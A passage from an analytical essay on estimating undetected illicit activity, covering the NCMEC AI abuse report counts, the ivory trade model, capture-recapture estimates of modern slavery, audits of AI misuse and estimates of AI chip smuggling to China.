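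Some of the increase may still have been real. Excluding Amazon's reports, there were at least 330,000 AI-related reports in 2025, about five times the total for 2024. But NCMEC could identify only about 7,000 reports of users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and another 133,000 lacked information on how AI was involved.

NCMEC's staff and the companies that report to it put different levels of effort into identifying AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 of the images and videos in these reports as AI-generated, while the companies had labelled just over 11,000. A count based on the companies' labels alone would have been less than a tenth as large.

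New laws can also change the figures. In 2024, Congress extended the duty to report to cover child sex trafficking. Reports of it rose from 5,976 in the first half of that year to 62,891 in the first half of 2025. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* attributes the increase to the new law. New York's forthcoming reporting duty for AI developers could cause a similar but smaller increase.

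### Effort data

Readers could interpret these counts much more easily if companies and agencies published a few facts about the search beside each one.

| Effort data | Use |
|---|---|
| Number of requests, accounts or shipments searched, and how many were off limits | Turns a count into a rate |
| Staff time by channel and type of harm | Shows where a rise may reflect extra searching |
| Start date of each detector, changes to its threshold and the cases it found | Separates new detection from new misuse |
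| How each case began (a filter, an investigator, a tip, a victim or the police) | Identifies cases that didn't depend on the provider's own search |
| Leads received, investigated and left waiting | Exposes a count that has hit the limit of staff capacity |
| False alarms and overturned bans | Corrects for wrongly recorded cases |
| Sign-ups refused by identity checks | Helps distinguish prevention from a failure to detect |
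| Laws, terms of service and counting rules in force | Dates any change in what people had to report |
| Which organisations reported, and for which months | Reveals gaps such as the missing American quarter |

Anthropic already separates some of its figures by detection method. Of the 15,079 child-safety reports it sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 matched known files and 2,018 came from a classifier for previously unknown material. Readers can get a consistent trend by following the matches alone, as long as the database of known files doesn't grow too quickly.

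Staff numbers and budgets are only a rough substitute for the detection rate, because doubling a team rarely doubles what it finds. A better approach is for a provider to run the old and new detectors on the same traffic for a while. Suppose the new detector finds 2.5 times as many real cases as the old one. The 400 cases in the opening example then correspond to 160 under the old detector, a 20% fall from the previous year's 200, which matches the true change. The provider still doesn't know how many cases both detectors missed, and estimating that number takes further statistical work.

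Companies might object to publishing effort data because some of it would help people avoid detection, such as the exact threshold of a filter or the types of account that nobody checks. They could give those details to a regulator in confidence, or publish them after replacing the detector. They could publish the ratio of 2.5 immediately, since it doesn't reveal what the detector looks for.

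## Estimating the cases that enforcement missed

The number of recorded cases (*C*) is the true number of cases (*F*) multiplied by the share that is recorded (*p*). Both *F* and *p* are unknown, and researchers need information beyond the case count to separate them. Researchers studying ivory smuggling use evidence of how hard each country searches, while those estimating the number of modern slavery victims use the overlap between different organisations' lists of victims.

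### The ivory model

Under CITES, the treaty that regulates trade in endangered species, member countries are supposed to report every seizure of illegal ivory within 90 days. The reports go into the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS) database. *Dissecting the Illegal Ivory Trade* (Underwood, Burn and Milliken, 2013) used over 11,000 of these records, from 1996 to 2011, to estimate how the smuggling itself had changed.

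A shipment appears in the database only if officers seize it and somebody then reports the seizure. Different agencies usually do these two jobs, and a country can be good at one and bad at the other. The model therefore has two rates:

expected reports = illegal transactions × seizure rate × reporting rate.

It applies this equation to 68 countries in each of 16 years, separately for six classes of ivory (raw or carved, in three weight ranges). The hard part is estimating how the two rates vary between countries and over time. If they were the same everywhere and never changed, the raw counts would show the trend even if the rates were unknown.

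The researchers could not get consistent figures for staff, budgets and training from 68 countries, so they tested 14 proxies and kept four.

| Stand-in | What it measures | Rate it helps predict |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement ratio | Of the previous year's seizures that involved the country, the fraction its own officers made | Seizure |
| Rule of law | A World Bank governance score | Seizure |
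| CITES reporting score | Annual reports the country has submitted, divided by its years of membership | Reporting |
| Data collection score | The fraction of the year's records that arrived automatically or because ETIS staff asked for them | Reporting |

The law enforcement ratio works because one shipment may pass through several countries. If foreign customs officers keep seizing ivory that came through a port where local officers seized none, the local officers are probably missing a lot.

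The model gives each stand-in a weight and converts the weighted scores into rates between 0 and 1. It represents smuggling in each country as a smooth curve over time, with its own starting level and slope. The researchers used a computer to find the range of weights and curves that fit the recorded seizures well, then added up the estimated transactions across countries and set the total for 1998 to 100.

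The smooth curves help separate changes in smuggling from changes in reporting. In most years, ETIS's reports of Cameroon's seizures came from campaign groups and other unofficial sources, but in 2004 they came from the government office responsible for CITES. If reports jump in such a year and fall back in the next, a smooth curve can't rise and fall that quickly, so the model attributes the jump to better reporting.

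This works only if the stand-ins affect the rates and not the amount of smuggling. A country with weak rule of law may seize a smaller share of smuggled ivory but also attract more smugglers. The extra smuggling would hide part of the effect of weak enforcement, and the model would probably correct too little for the countries that need the largest correction.

The correction can still reverse a comparison between countries. The United States reported many more small seizures of raw ivory than Cameroon did. After adjusting for how often each country seized ivory and reported its seizures, Underwood and colleagues estimated that Cameroon had about as many small illegal raw ivory transactions as the United States from 1996 to 1998, and increasingly more after that. Worldwide, illegal ivory transactions roughly tripled between 1998 and 2011.

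But the model can't be used to estimate how many transactions there were. The stand-ins may show that one country seizes ivory at twice the rate of another, but not whether the rates are 10% and 5% or 2% and 1%. For the same number of seizures, the second pair would imply five times as many transactions. An index of 300 therefore means three times the 1998 level, which is itself unknown.

### Objections to the ivory index

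Countries have good reason to care about the results, because CITES used an analysis built partly on this model to place nine countries and territories, including China, Thailand and Kenya, under special oversight. CITES later commissioned an independent review, which the consultants finished in November 2021. Belgium and China commented on the draft. According to CITES, the consultants did not accept all the proposed changes, because the review was independent. Countries can also check the records that concern them, though CITES had to remind them to in 2023 and 2024.

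CINOA, a federation of art dealers, warned in *CoP20 CITES* (2025) against drawing conclusions about legal ivory markets from seizure statistics alone. Its members have a commercial interest in those markets, but this narrow point is sound. Underwood and colleagues say their index can't show why smuggling rose. For example, it can't show whether the legal ivory sales that CITES allowed in 1999 and 2008 had any effect.

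Another, simpler mistake is to treat a share of seizures as a share of smuggling. EIA (2025), a briefing from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, cites an estimate from the latest ETIS report that Japan accounted for 10% of the worked-ivory seizures made in China from 2006 to 2023. That figure partly reflects whom Chinese customs officers chose to search.

The model also has two technical weaknesses. It uses the same seizure rate for all six classes of ivory, so if officers got better at finding only large shipments, the model would wrongly show an increase in large shipments. And the researchers could check its predictions only against the seizures in the database, because nobody knows the true amount of smuggling.

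### Two overlapping lists

Capture-recapture can estimate a total without data on effort. *Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2014) explains the method with fish. Someone catches 100 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back, then catches another 100 later. If 20 of these have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish, so the pond holds about 500.

The same reasoning applies to misuse cases. Suppose an AI provider has a list of 300 cases from one year, the firms that respond to break-ins have a list of 200, and 30 cases are on both. The provider found 30 of the responders' 200 cases, or 15%. If its 300 cases are also 15% of all the cases there were, the total is

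300 × 200 / 30 = 2,000.

The two lists contain 470 different cases out of an estimated total of about 2,000, so about 1,530 are on neither list. The 95% confidence interval for the total is roughly 1,400 to 2,600, and it accounts only for chance.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a case no more or less likely to be on the other. Referrals break this assumption. For example, OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about the fake posts in Kenya, and responders may tell a provider when they find one of its keys on a victim's network. If referrals raise the overlap from 30 to 60 and the lists stay the same length, the estimate falls to 1,000, even though the amount of misuse hasn't changed.

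Matching errors matter just as much. If 10 of the 30 shared cases appear under different names on the two lists, and the person comparing them misses those matches, the estimate rises to 3,000.

Some operators are also easier for everyone to catch. Suppose there are 1,000 careless operators and 4,000 careful ones, and the provider and the responders each independently find 30% of the careless operators and 5% of the careful ones. Each list then has 500 cases, 100 of which are on both, and the estimate is 2,500. This is half the true number, because the careless operators are more likely to be on both lists, so the lists overlap more than they would if all operators were equally easy to catch.

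The estimate doesn't count cases that could never appear on either list. Another 5,000 people could be running scams with open-weight models on their own computers, but if their victims never call a responder, both lists and the estimate of 2,000 would stay the same.

### Adding a third list

A third list makes it possible to correct for referrals. In the version of the example where referrals raised the overlap to 60, the third list could be a police list of 200 cases.

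| | Provider and responders | Provider only | Responders only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the police list | 6 | 24 | 14 | 156 |
| Not on the police list | 54 | 216 | 126 | Unknown |

The top row is complete, so it shows how strongly the provider's and responders' lists are linked. If they were independent, 6 × 156 would be about equal to 24 × 14. It is actually 2.79 times as large. If the link is equally strong among cases the police don't know about, the unknown number is

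2.79 × 216 × 126 / 54 = 1,404.

Adding the 596 known cases gives 2,000, so the third list has undone the damage from the referrals.

The estimate assumes that the link is equally strong in both rows, which statisticians call the assumption of no three-way interaction. Every method of this type needs some version of this assumption. Nobody can test it here, because that would require the missing number. If the provider and responders mostly refer cases that the police haven't heard of, the true ratio in the second row might be 4, and the total would be about 2,600.

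The result also depends heavily on the smallest numbers in the table. One more case that appeared on all three lists would raise the estimate by 235 cases.

### Modern slavery in Britain

The best-known use of this method on a hidden crime is Bernard Silverman's 2014 estimate of the number of modern slavery victims in Britain. Silverman, a statistician, was then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, and his estimate became part of the government's strategy for the Modern Slavery Act of 2015.

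The National Crime Agency identified 2,744 potential victims in 2013. Silverman sorted them into six lists by who had reported them, then merged the agency's list with the police list.

| List | Potential victims on this list only |
|---|---|
| Police and National Crime Agency | 995 |
| Government organisations | 695 |
| Charities and other non-governmental organisations | 463 |
| General public | 316 |
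| Local authorities | 54 |

The other 221 people were on more than one list, but only seven of them were on three or more.

Silverman fitted a model that predicts how many people should appear on each combination of lists, using a term for the size of each list and terms for links between pairs of lists. In the model, being on the local authorities' list multiplied the odds of being on the charities' list by about 4.6, which reflects how often local authorities refer people to charities. Cases that the public reported were less likely to be on the police, charity or government lists, perhaps because members of the public often gave too few details for anyone to match the cases to those lists.

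The model estimated that about 8,570 victims were on no list. Adding the 2,744 known victims gives a total of 11,313, with a 95% confidence interval of 9,918 to 13,046. The government quoted the total as 10,000 to 13,000. Silverman called the findings tentative, and said in *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK* (2020), a blog post for the Office for National Statistics, that they always had been.

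### The argument over the estimate

Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that nobody should use the method to count victims of modern slavery, partly because of how Silverman's procedure calculated the margin of error. The procedure used the data to choose six of the ten possible links between pairs of five lists, then calculated the margin of error as if those six had been known to be right from the start.

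To see how much this mattered, Whitehead and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial datasets that resembled the British one, with a true hidden number of 8,432. The procedure's 95% intervals contained that number only 39.1% of the time, and its average estimate was 12,193. Including all ten links raised that share to 94.4%, but on the real data it widened the range for all victims to between 6,155 and 20,761.

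Their other objection was to the assumption about three-way interactions. When they used another standard method for choosing the model's terms, two three-way terms stayed in and the estimate fell to 5,552, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485. This whole interval lies below Silverman's. They also cited two analyses of Dutch data that produced estimates of 17,812 and 7,840 victims in 2014.

*Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) defended the method, arguing in part that the artificial datasets should have left out the four links that the original analysis had found insignificant. *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) replied that the method ought to work whatever the truth is.

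The critics were largely right about the margin of error. Silverman later recalculated it with a bootstrap, which repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of links, on many resampled versions of the data. The new range, 9,300 to 14,300, was about 60% wider than the original. Silverman, Chan and Vincent (2023) write in *Bootstrapping Multiple Systems Estimates to Account for Model Selection* that intervals that ignore the choice of model give an "over-optimistic impression" of accuracy. A bootstrap doesn't help with the three-way assumption, though, because resampling the known cases provides no information about the link among the unknown ones.

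*On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) tests four estimation methods on groups whose size is already known. One group was the 94 people on the British local authorities' list. The other lists contained 40 of them, and the task was to estimate the full number from the overlaps between those other lists among the 40. Binette and Steorts ran similar tests with other lists and with Dutch and Australian data. A refined version of Silverman's method did best, with 95% intervals that contained the true number about 90% of the time. The worst method's intervals contained it 60% of the time.

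Binette and Steorts found these results highly encouraging, but everyone in the tests had already come to some organisation's attention. The tests therefore can't show how well the methods work for people who are much harder to find.

Their other results were less reassuring. For the full British data, the refined method gave an interval of 10,000 to 15,000. A very slight change to the threshold for including a link widened it to between 10,000 and 30,000, and adding or removing a few cases could do the same. They also calculated that when some people are more likely than others to appear on any list, even modest differences could make the estimate half the true number. Using more than three lists hardly helped.

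In 2020, Britain's Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the method. But the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), a review by researchers at the University of Nottingham, called it the least biased and most cost-efficient way to estimate the total number of victims, and recommended a new estimate every three years.

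The Home Office can't currently estimate the number of missed cases from its main database. When several organisations refer the same person, its staff merge the referrals into one record, which removes duplicates but also the information about overlap that the method relies on. The review recommends keeping a separate column for each source.

Whitehead and colleagues would rather track the number of known victims and adjust for known changes in detection. That avoids the untestable assumption, but the result depends on how well anyone can measure those changes. The 2014 estimate is good evidence that the authorities had missed many victims, but I would not trust its range of 10,000 to 13,000.

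 The evidence supports a wider one.

### What AI companies would have to share

An AI version of the ivory model would have providers in place of countries. Each provider would have a detection rate and a publication rate, and the effort data from the previous section would replace the stand-ins. A close equivalent of the law enforcement ratio is the fraction of known cases involving a provider's model that the provider found itself.

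The small number of AI providers makes this approach difficult. The ivory model's estimate of how effort affects seizures was fitted to data from 68 countries over 16 years, which gives 1,088 data points. Five providers over three years would give 15. The assumption of smooth change is also doubtful for AI, since the number of new altered models on Hugging Face nearly quadrupled once a tool automated the process of altering them. For now, providers could publish the effort data and let readers make rough adjustments.

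Capture-recapture needs less historical data but more cooperation between the organisations. They would have to agree on what counts as a case, cover the same period, and use shared case identifiers that show when two lists contain the same operation. A neutral body could create these identifiers from network addresses, web domains and payment details, without showing each company the others' customers.

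Cooperation can also distort the estimate. Whitehead and colleagues warn that agencies that compare their lists will naturally start to work together, and their lists will then no longer be independent. AI companies should keep warning each other about attacks, but they can record when and how they first learned of each case so that an analyst can separate independent discoveries from referrals.

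The channels differ in how close they are to meeting these conditions.

| Channel | Lists that might overlap | Main obstacle | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resellers | Providers' records, public advertisements | One reseller may use many names and accounts | Yes, for resellers but not their customers |
| Stolen keys and accounts | Providers' records, break-in responders, police | No shared case identifiers, and frequent referrals | As a trial |
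| Illicit distillation | Several providers' records | Very few known operators | No |
| Smuggled chips | Customs, manufacturers, court records | Agencies often work on the same cases | No |
| Stolen weights | Companies' network records, intelligence agencies | No confirmed public cases as of December 2025 | No |
| Altered open-weight models | Break-in responders, police | Much private use could never appear on any list | No |

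Resellers are the most promising group to estimate because outsiders can find them through advertisements, while a provider can find them through its traffic. Researchers could buy access from each advertised reseller and send a distinctive request for the provider to look for in its logs. The estimated total would probably be too low, because resellers that advertise widely are likely to have more traffic and so appear on both lists.

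### Random audits

Biologists can often plan their catches so that one catch doesn't affect the other. *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) contrasts this with human rights research, where statisticians have to use whatever lists exist. AI providers are better placed than human rights researchers because they can draw a random sample of their own accounts.

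Reviewers would examine each account in the sample without knowing whether the provider had already caught it. If they found 40 real cases, six of which were among the provider's 300, the detection rate would be 6/40, or 15%, and the estimated total would again be 2,000. The arithmetic is the same as in capture-recapture, but random selection ensures that the sample doesn't favour the cases the provider was likely to find. The result would still be imprecise, because with only 40 cases the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 30%, and the total from about 1,000 to 5,300.

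If people are misusing a provider's model through 2,000 of its 10 million accounts, reviewers would have to examine about 200,000 randomly chosen accounts to find 40 cases. The Anti-Slavery Commissioner's review raises the same problem with simple random surveys of the British population, which would be unlikely to find many victims.

Sampling suspicious accounts more heavily reduces the number of reviews needed. A provider might have 100,000 accounts that its classifier rated as somewhat suspicious but did not flag. If reviewers check 2,000 of these at random and find 20 cases, the whole group probably contains about 1,000. They might also check 10,000 of the remaining 9.9 million accounts and find nothing, which is still consistent with up to about 3,000 missed cases in that group. If the provider has caught 300 cases, its detection rate could be anywhere from 7% to 23%, even before allowing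 for sampling error in the suspicious group.

Scaling up the sample also multiplies the reviewers' mistakes, so each false alarm among those 10,000 ordinary accounts would add 990 cases to the estimate. Reviewers will miss some misuse too, such as the Russian buyer's requests, which each looked mundane, and they can't read messages that a zero-retention service never kept. An audit therefore measures detection only against the misuse that a careful reviewer could recognise. Customers may object to strangers reading their conversations, so a provider would need strict limits on who sees the sample and what they can do with it.

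Even one good audit would help estimate misuse at other companies. If a model like the one for ivory showed that a second provider detected misuse at half the audited provider's rate, researchers could use the audit to calculate the second provider's actual detection rate and convert the index into an approximate total.

Audits of providers can't cover models on private computers, but audits can also be used to track chips. An inspector could pick serial numbers at random from a manufacturer's sales records and check whether each chip is where the buyer said it would be. Without such checks, anyone estimating the number of smuggled chips from known cases has to assume what share of them get caught.

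## Estimating how many AI chips are smuggled to China

Smuggled chips are easier to estimate than most illicit AI flows because they are physical goods. The most detailed attempt is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the AI computing power in China.

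The figure combines two estimates. One is based on known cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, and the other on sellers of restricted chips inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip leaves that supply chain and then passes through one of these sellers, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

### The known cases

Epoch AI found 12 smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025 in indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases involve about 157,000 chips. Many are Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, some of which have about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the total is equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for 89% of that computing power.

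The larger case, at 141,000 H100-equivalents, involves the American server maker Supermicro. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the company, alleging that they diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent most of them on to China. But the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI infers from other passages that at least half of the servers arrived, so its model uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. Counting only the $510 million would reduce the estimate for this case to about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

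The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100-equivalents, as an alleged diversion. Missing chips are weaker evidence of diversion than chips found in China, because they might be in storage or at another site. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*, citing the New York Times, describes an American official's visit to a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia, where Nvidia equipment was still in boxes. The model therefore allows for any number of diverted chips between zero and 50,000.

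The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026 (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and points to inspections by Nvidia and by American and Malaysian officials. But inspections can be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the Supermicro defendants allegedly shipped the real servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers.

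Some smaller cases have better evidence, but often for only part of the claim. Epoch AI lists about 10,000 chips for Aperia, another Singapore cloud company. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* reports that Bloomberg traced 22 servers from Aperia to a Chinese company, partly by their serial numbers. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 176. Aperia denies wrongdoing.

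A guilty plea can also cover more chips than reached China. The Texas company Hao Global admitted to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. That would be about 6,400 chips at $25,000 each, the price implied by another case on the list. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that investigators believe reached China.

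### From cases to a total

The model also makes two general adjustments. It assumes that about 80% of what the cases allege is accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%, and that the cases represent about 25% of all smuggling. Applied to the whole list, these medians give

282,000 × 0.8 / 0.25 = about 900,000.

The published median for this method is only 530,000, mainly because the model first discounts the two largest cases. Taking the midpoint of each case's range counts three-quarters of Supermicro's alleged total, or about 106,000, and half of Megaspeed's, or about 55,500. The other ten cases add about 30,000, bringing the list to about 191,000. The same adjustments then give about 610,000. The remaining gap depends on the shape of the probability distributions. For example, the model may assign a higher probability to a small diversion by Megaspeed than to a large one.

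The detection rate matters more than any of these discounts.

| Assumed detection rate | Total if every case counts in full | Total with the two largest cases discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |

The published 90% interval for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that width comes from the detection rate alone.

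Epoch AI based the detection rate on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, not on data about chips. It considers these crimes a closer comparison than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves false paperwork and investigators who catch a repeat offender can often reconstruct earlier shipments. That is a reasonable argument for a rate above the share of shipments that customs officers seize, but it doesn't establish that the rate is 25%.

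The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, has less power to investigate than tax authorities, which can usually demand records from the people they suspect. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, reports that BIS has six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. This suggests a lower detection rate and therefore more smuggling. But journalists have investigated chip smuggling for years, and a scheme worth billions of dollars is hard to hide from them.

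Epoch AI also gives two different upper ends for the rate. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used 60%. If the rate follows a lognormal distribution, its median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, which is 24.5% for 10% and 60% but 28% for 10% and 80%. Using the main text's 80% makes the lowest plausible total about a quarter lower than the note implies.

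### Counting sellers inside China

The second estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal there, so vendors advertise and talk to reporters. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024. For 2025, when journalists published fewer counts, it widened the range to between 20 and 200.

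The model uses a range of 204 to 12,000 chips sold per vendor per year. It allows for much larger vendors between April and July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of chips in those months, almost $400 million of it through one seller.

The geometric mean of the two ends (the square root of their product) is again a useful midpoint. For 2024 it gives about 75 vendors selling 1,565 chips each, or 118,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82% of smuggled chips and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 144,000. The total could be much higher if there were a few very large vendors.

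This method doesn't need a detection rate for smuggling cases, but the upper end of its range for sales per vendor is 59 times the lower end. Brokers may sell the same chips to one another, so adding up their sales could count some chips twice. A seller may also advertise chips it never had. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* describes a company that advertised 80 advanced servers to Russian customers in October 2026. Investigators at the data firm WireScreen couldn't confirm that any of the company's shipments contained restricted Nvidia chips.

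### Combining the two estimates

The vendor method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The case method gives a median of 530,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, which is above the midpoint of the two medians (615,000) even though it gives more weight to the case method. This is because each run of the simulation draws one value from each estimate and averages those values, rather than averaging the medians.

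To see why this raises the median, suppose two estimates are each equally likely to be 200,000, 500,000 or 1.1 million. Each has a median of 500,000, but if they vary independently, the median of their average is 650,000, because a single draw of 1.1 million brings the average to at least that much.

Averaging the two methods' estimates also narrows the interval, since a very low draw from one method seldom coincides with a very low draw from the other. The combined lower limit is 290,000, compared with 180,000 for the case method alone and 230,000 for the vendor method alone. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, but the case method alone would put the chance of a total below 300,000 at roughly one in five.

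The two methods rely on some of the same evidence. Five of the 12 cases also appear in the evidence on sales, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found for sale may be the same ones as in the Supermicro indictment. Because the narrower interval is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated, an interval of about 200,000 to 2 million would be more cautious.

### How far other estimates are independent

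Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS says the model has two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large quantities directly from server makers and send some on to China.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and adds a new simulation for 2025. The table gives the median estimates in H100-equivalents.

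| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The first two figures for 2024 cover the same roughly 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk treats each chip as equal to one H100, while Epoch AI's conversion assumes that about a third are older and weaker. Much of the difference for 2025 also comes from assumptions about which types of chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwell chips, a larger share than in ChinaTalk's estimate.

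These three estimates share sources, so they are more like successive versions of one estimate than separate ones. Epoch AI took its vendor numbers for 2024 and most of its range for sales per vendor from CNAS. For 2025, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both relied on the Financial Times report and the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI's only substantially different method of estimating the total uses the case list and its detection rate.

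Later work can also use earlier estimates as assumptions. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank where Fist also works, assumed that China would smuggle 4% of planned American chip output in 2026, or about 276,000 chips. Readers could easily mistake that number for a new measurement.

News of one large case can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 chips to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges became public. In November 2026, The Information alleged a larger case, in which a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 chips into China since 2023. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that Reuters could not verify this. If the allegation is true, Epoch AI's allowance of 50,000 chips for Megaspeed may have been far too low.

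A new case should raise the estimated total only if it is larger than people would have expected from the estimate. The original calculation already assumed that 75% of smuggling was undetected, and this case could be part of that 75%. Most of the chips were reportedly H100s and H200s, so replacing Megaspeed's 111,000 with 240,000 raises the case list to 411,000. Repeating the calculation with the new list would raise the simple total from 900,000 to 1.3 million. If the total were left unchanged, the detection rate would instead rise from 25% to about 36%.

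### The gap in trade data

Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't rely on indictments or vendors' accounts. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

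Smuggling could produce a gap in this direction because smugglers have more reason to lie in Malaysia, where re-exporting the chips requires a permit, than in China, where selling them is legal. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers declared as ordinary electronics at Kuala Lumpur's airport. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officials linked the network behind the shipment to at least five cases worth over $25 million, which is less than 1% of the gap.

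There are also innocent explanations for the gap. Customs agencies usually record imports by the country where the goods were made, but exports by the destination known at the time of shipping. If a distributor in Hong Kong buys a server built in Malaysia and sells it to a Chinese company, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia builds many servers, and TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro's new facilities in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. Many of the servers in the Chinese figures may also contain no restricted chips. Shipping and insurance costs, which often appear in import values but not export values, would explain only a small part of the gap.

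Analysts could test these explanations by checking whether Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore are large enough to account for the gap, and whether a similar gap existed before the export controls. If one did, less of the current gap would be due to smuggling.

If the whole $3.2 billion trade gap was smuggled hardware, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the average price in the Supermicro case. Black-market prices can be up to twice as high, so if the Chinese figures reflect those, the number could be as low as about 90,000. Because the gap doesn't capture chips smuggled through other routes, it is compatible with the published estimate of 660,000 but also with a much smaller one.

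Nvidia's accounts aren't enough to determine how many chips are smuggled to China, because the company reports sales by the customer's billing location, not by where the chips go, as TrendForce notes. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia says it complies with export controls and that its own inquiry found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed, according to Protos' *How Alice Huang helped Nvidia with Chinese export restrictions*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. He has also argued that AI servers are too big and heavy to smuggle in large volumes, since one Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons.

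The weight doesn't seem to have stopped smugglers. A rack with 72 restricted Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre in 2026. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the rack's manufacturer, Gigabyte, used the serial numbers to trace it to a Malaysian customer. Gigabyte says it had the required export permits and an agreement that barred the customer from reselling to restricted destinations.

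Nvidia may not always know who receives its hardware. It blocked sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* cites New York Times findings that more than $800 million worth reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. Nvidia says it refuses a server maker's sale if Megaspeed is the named customer, but that check would fail if the server maker named someone else.

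Nvidia has a stronger point about scale. When a security firm found 32 restricted chips running in a Chinese telecom network, Nvidia replied that tens of millions of its chips operate in approved countries, according to IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips*. The two sides disagree less on this than it may seem, because Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is only about 3% of the world's AI total. Smuggling could therefore be a small problem for Nvidia and still supply a large part of China's AI computing power.

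### What the total leaves out

Epoch AI's estimate counts only chips that physically entered China, so its largest omission is the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could also use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in other countries (90% interval: 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. Including rented computing power also lowers smuggling's share of the total, which is about a third in Epoch AI's estimate and 16% in ChinaTalk's.

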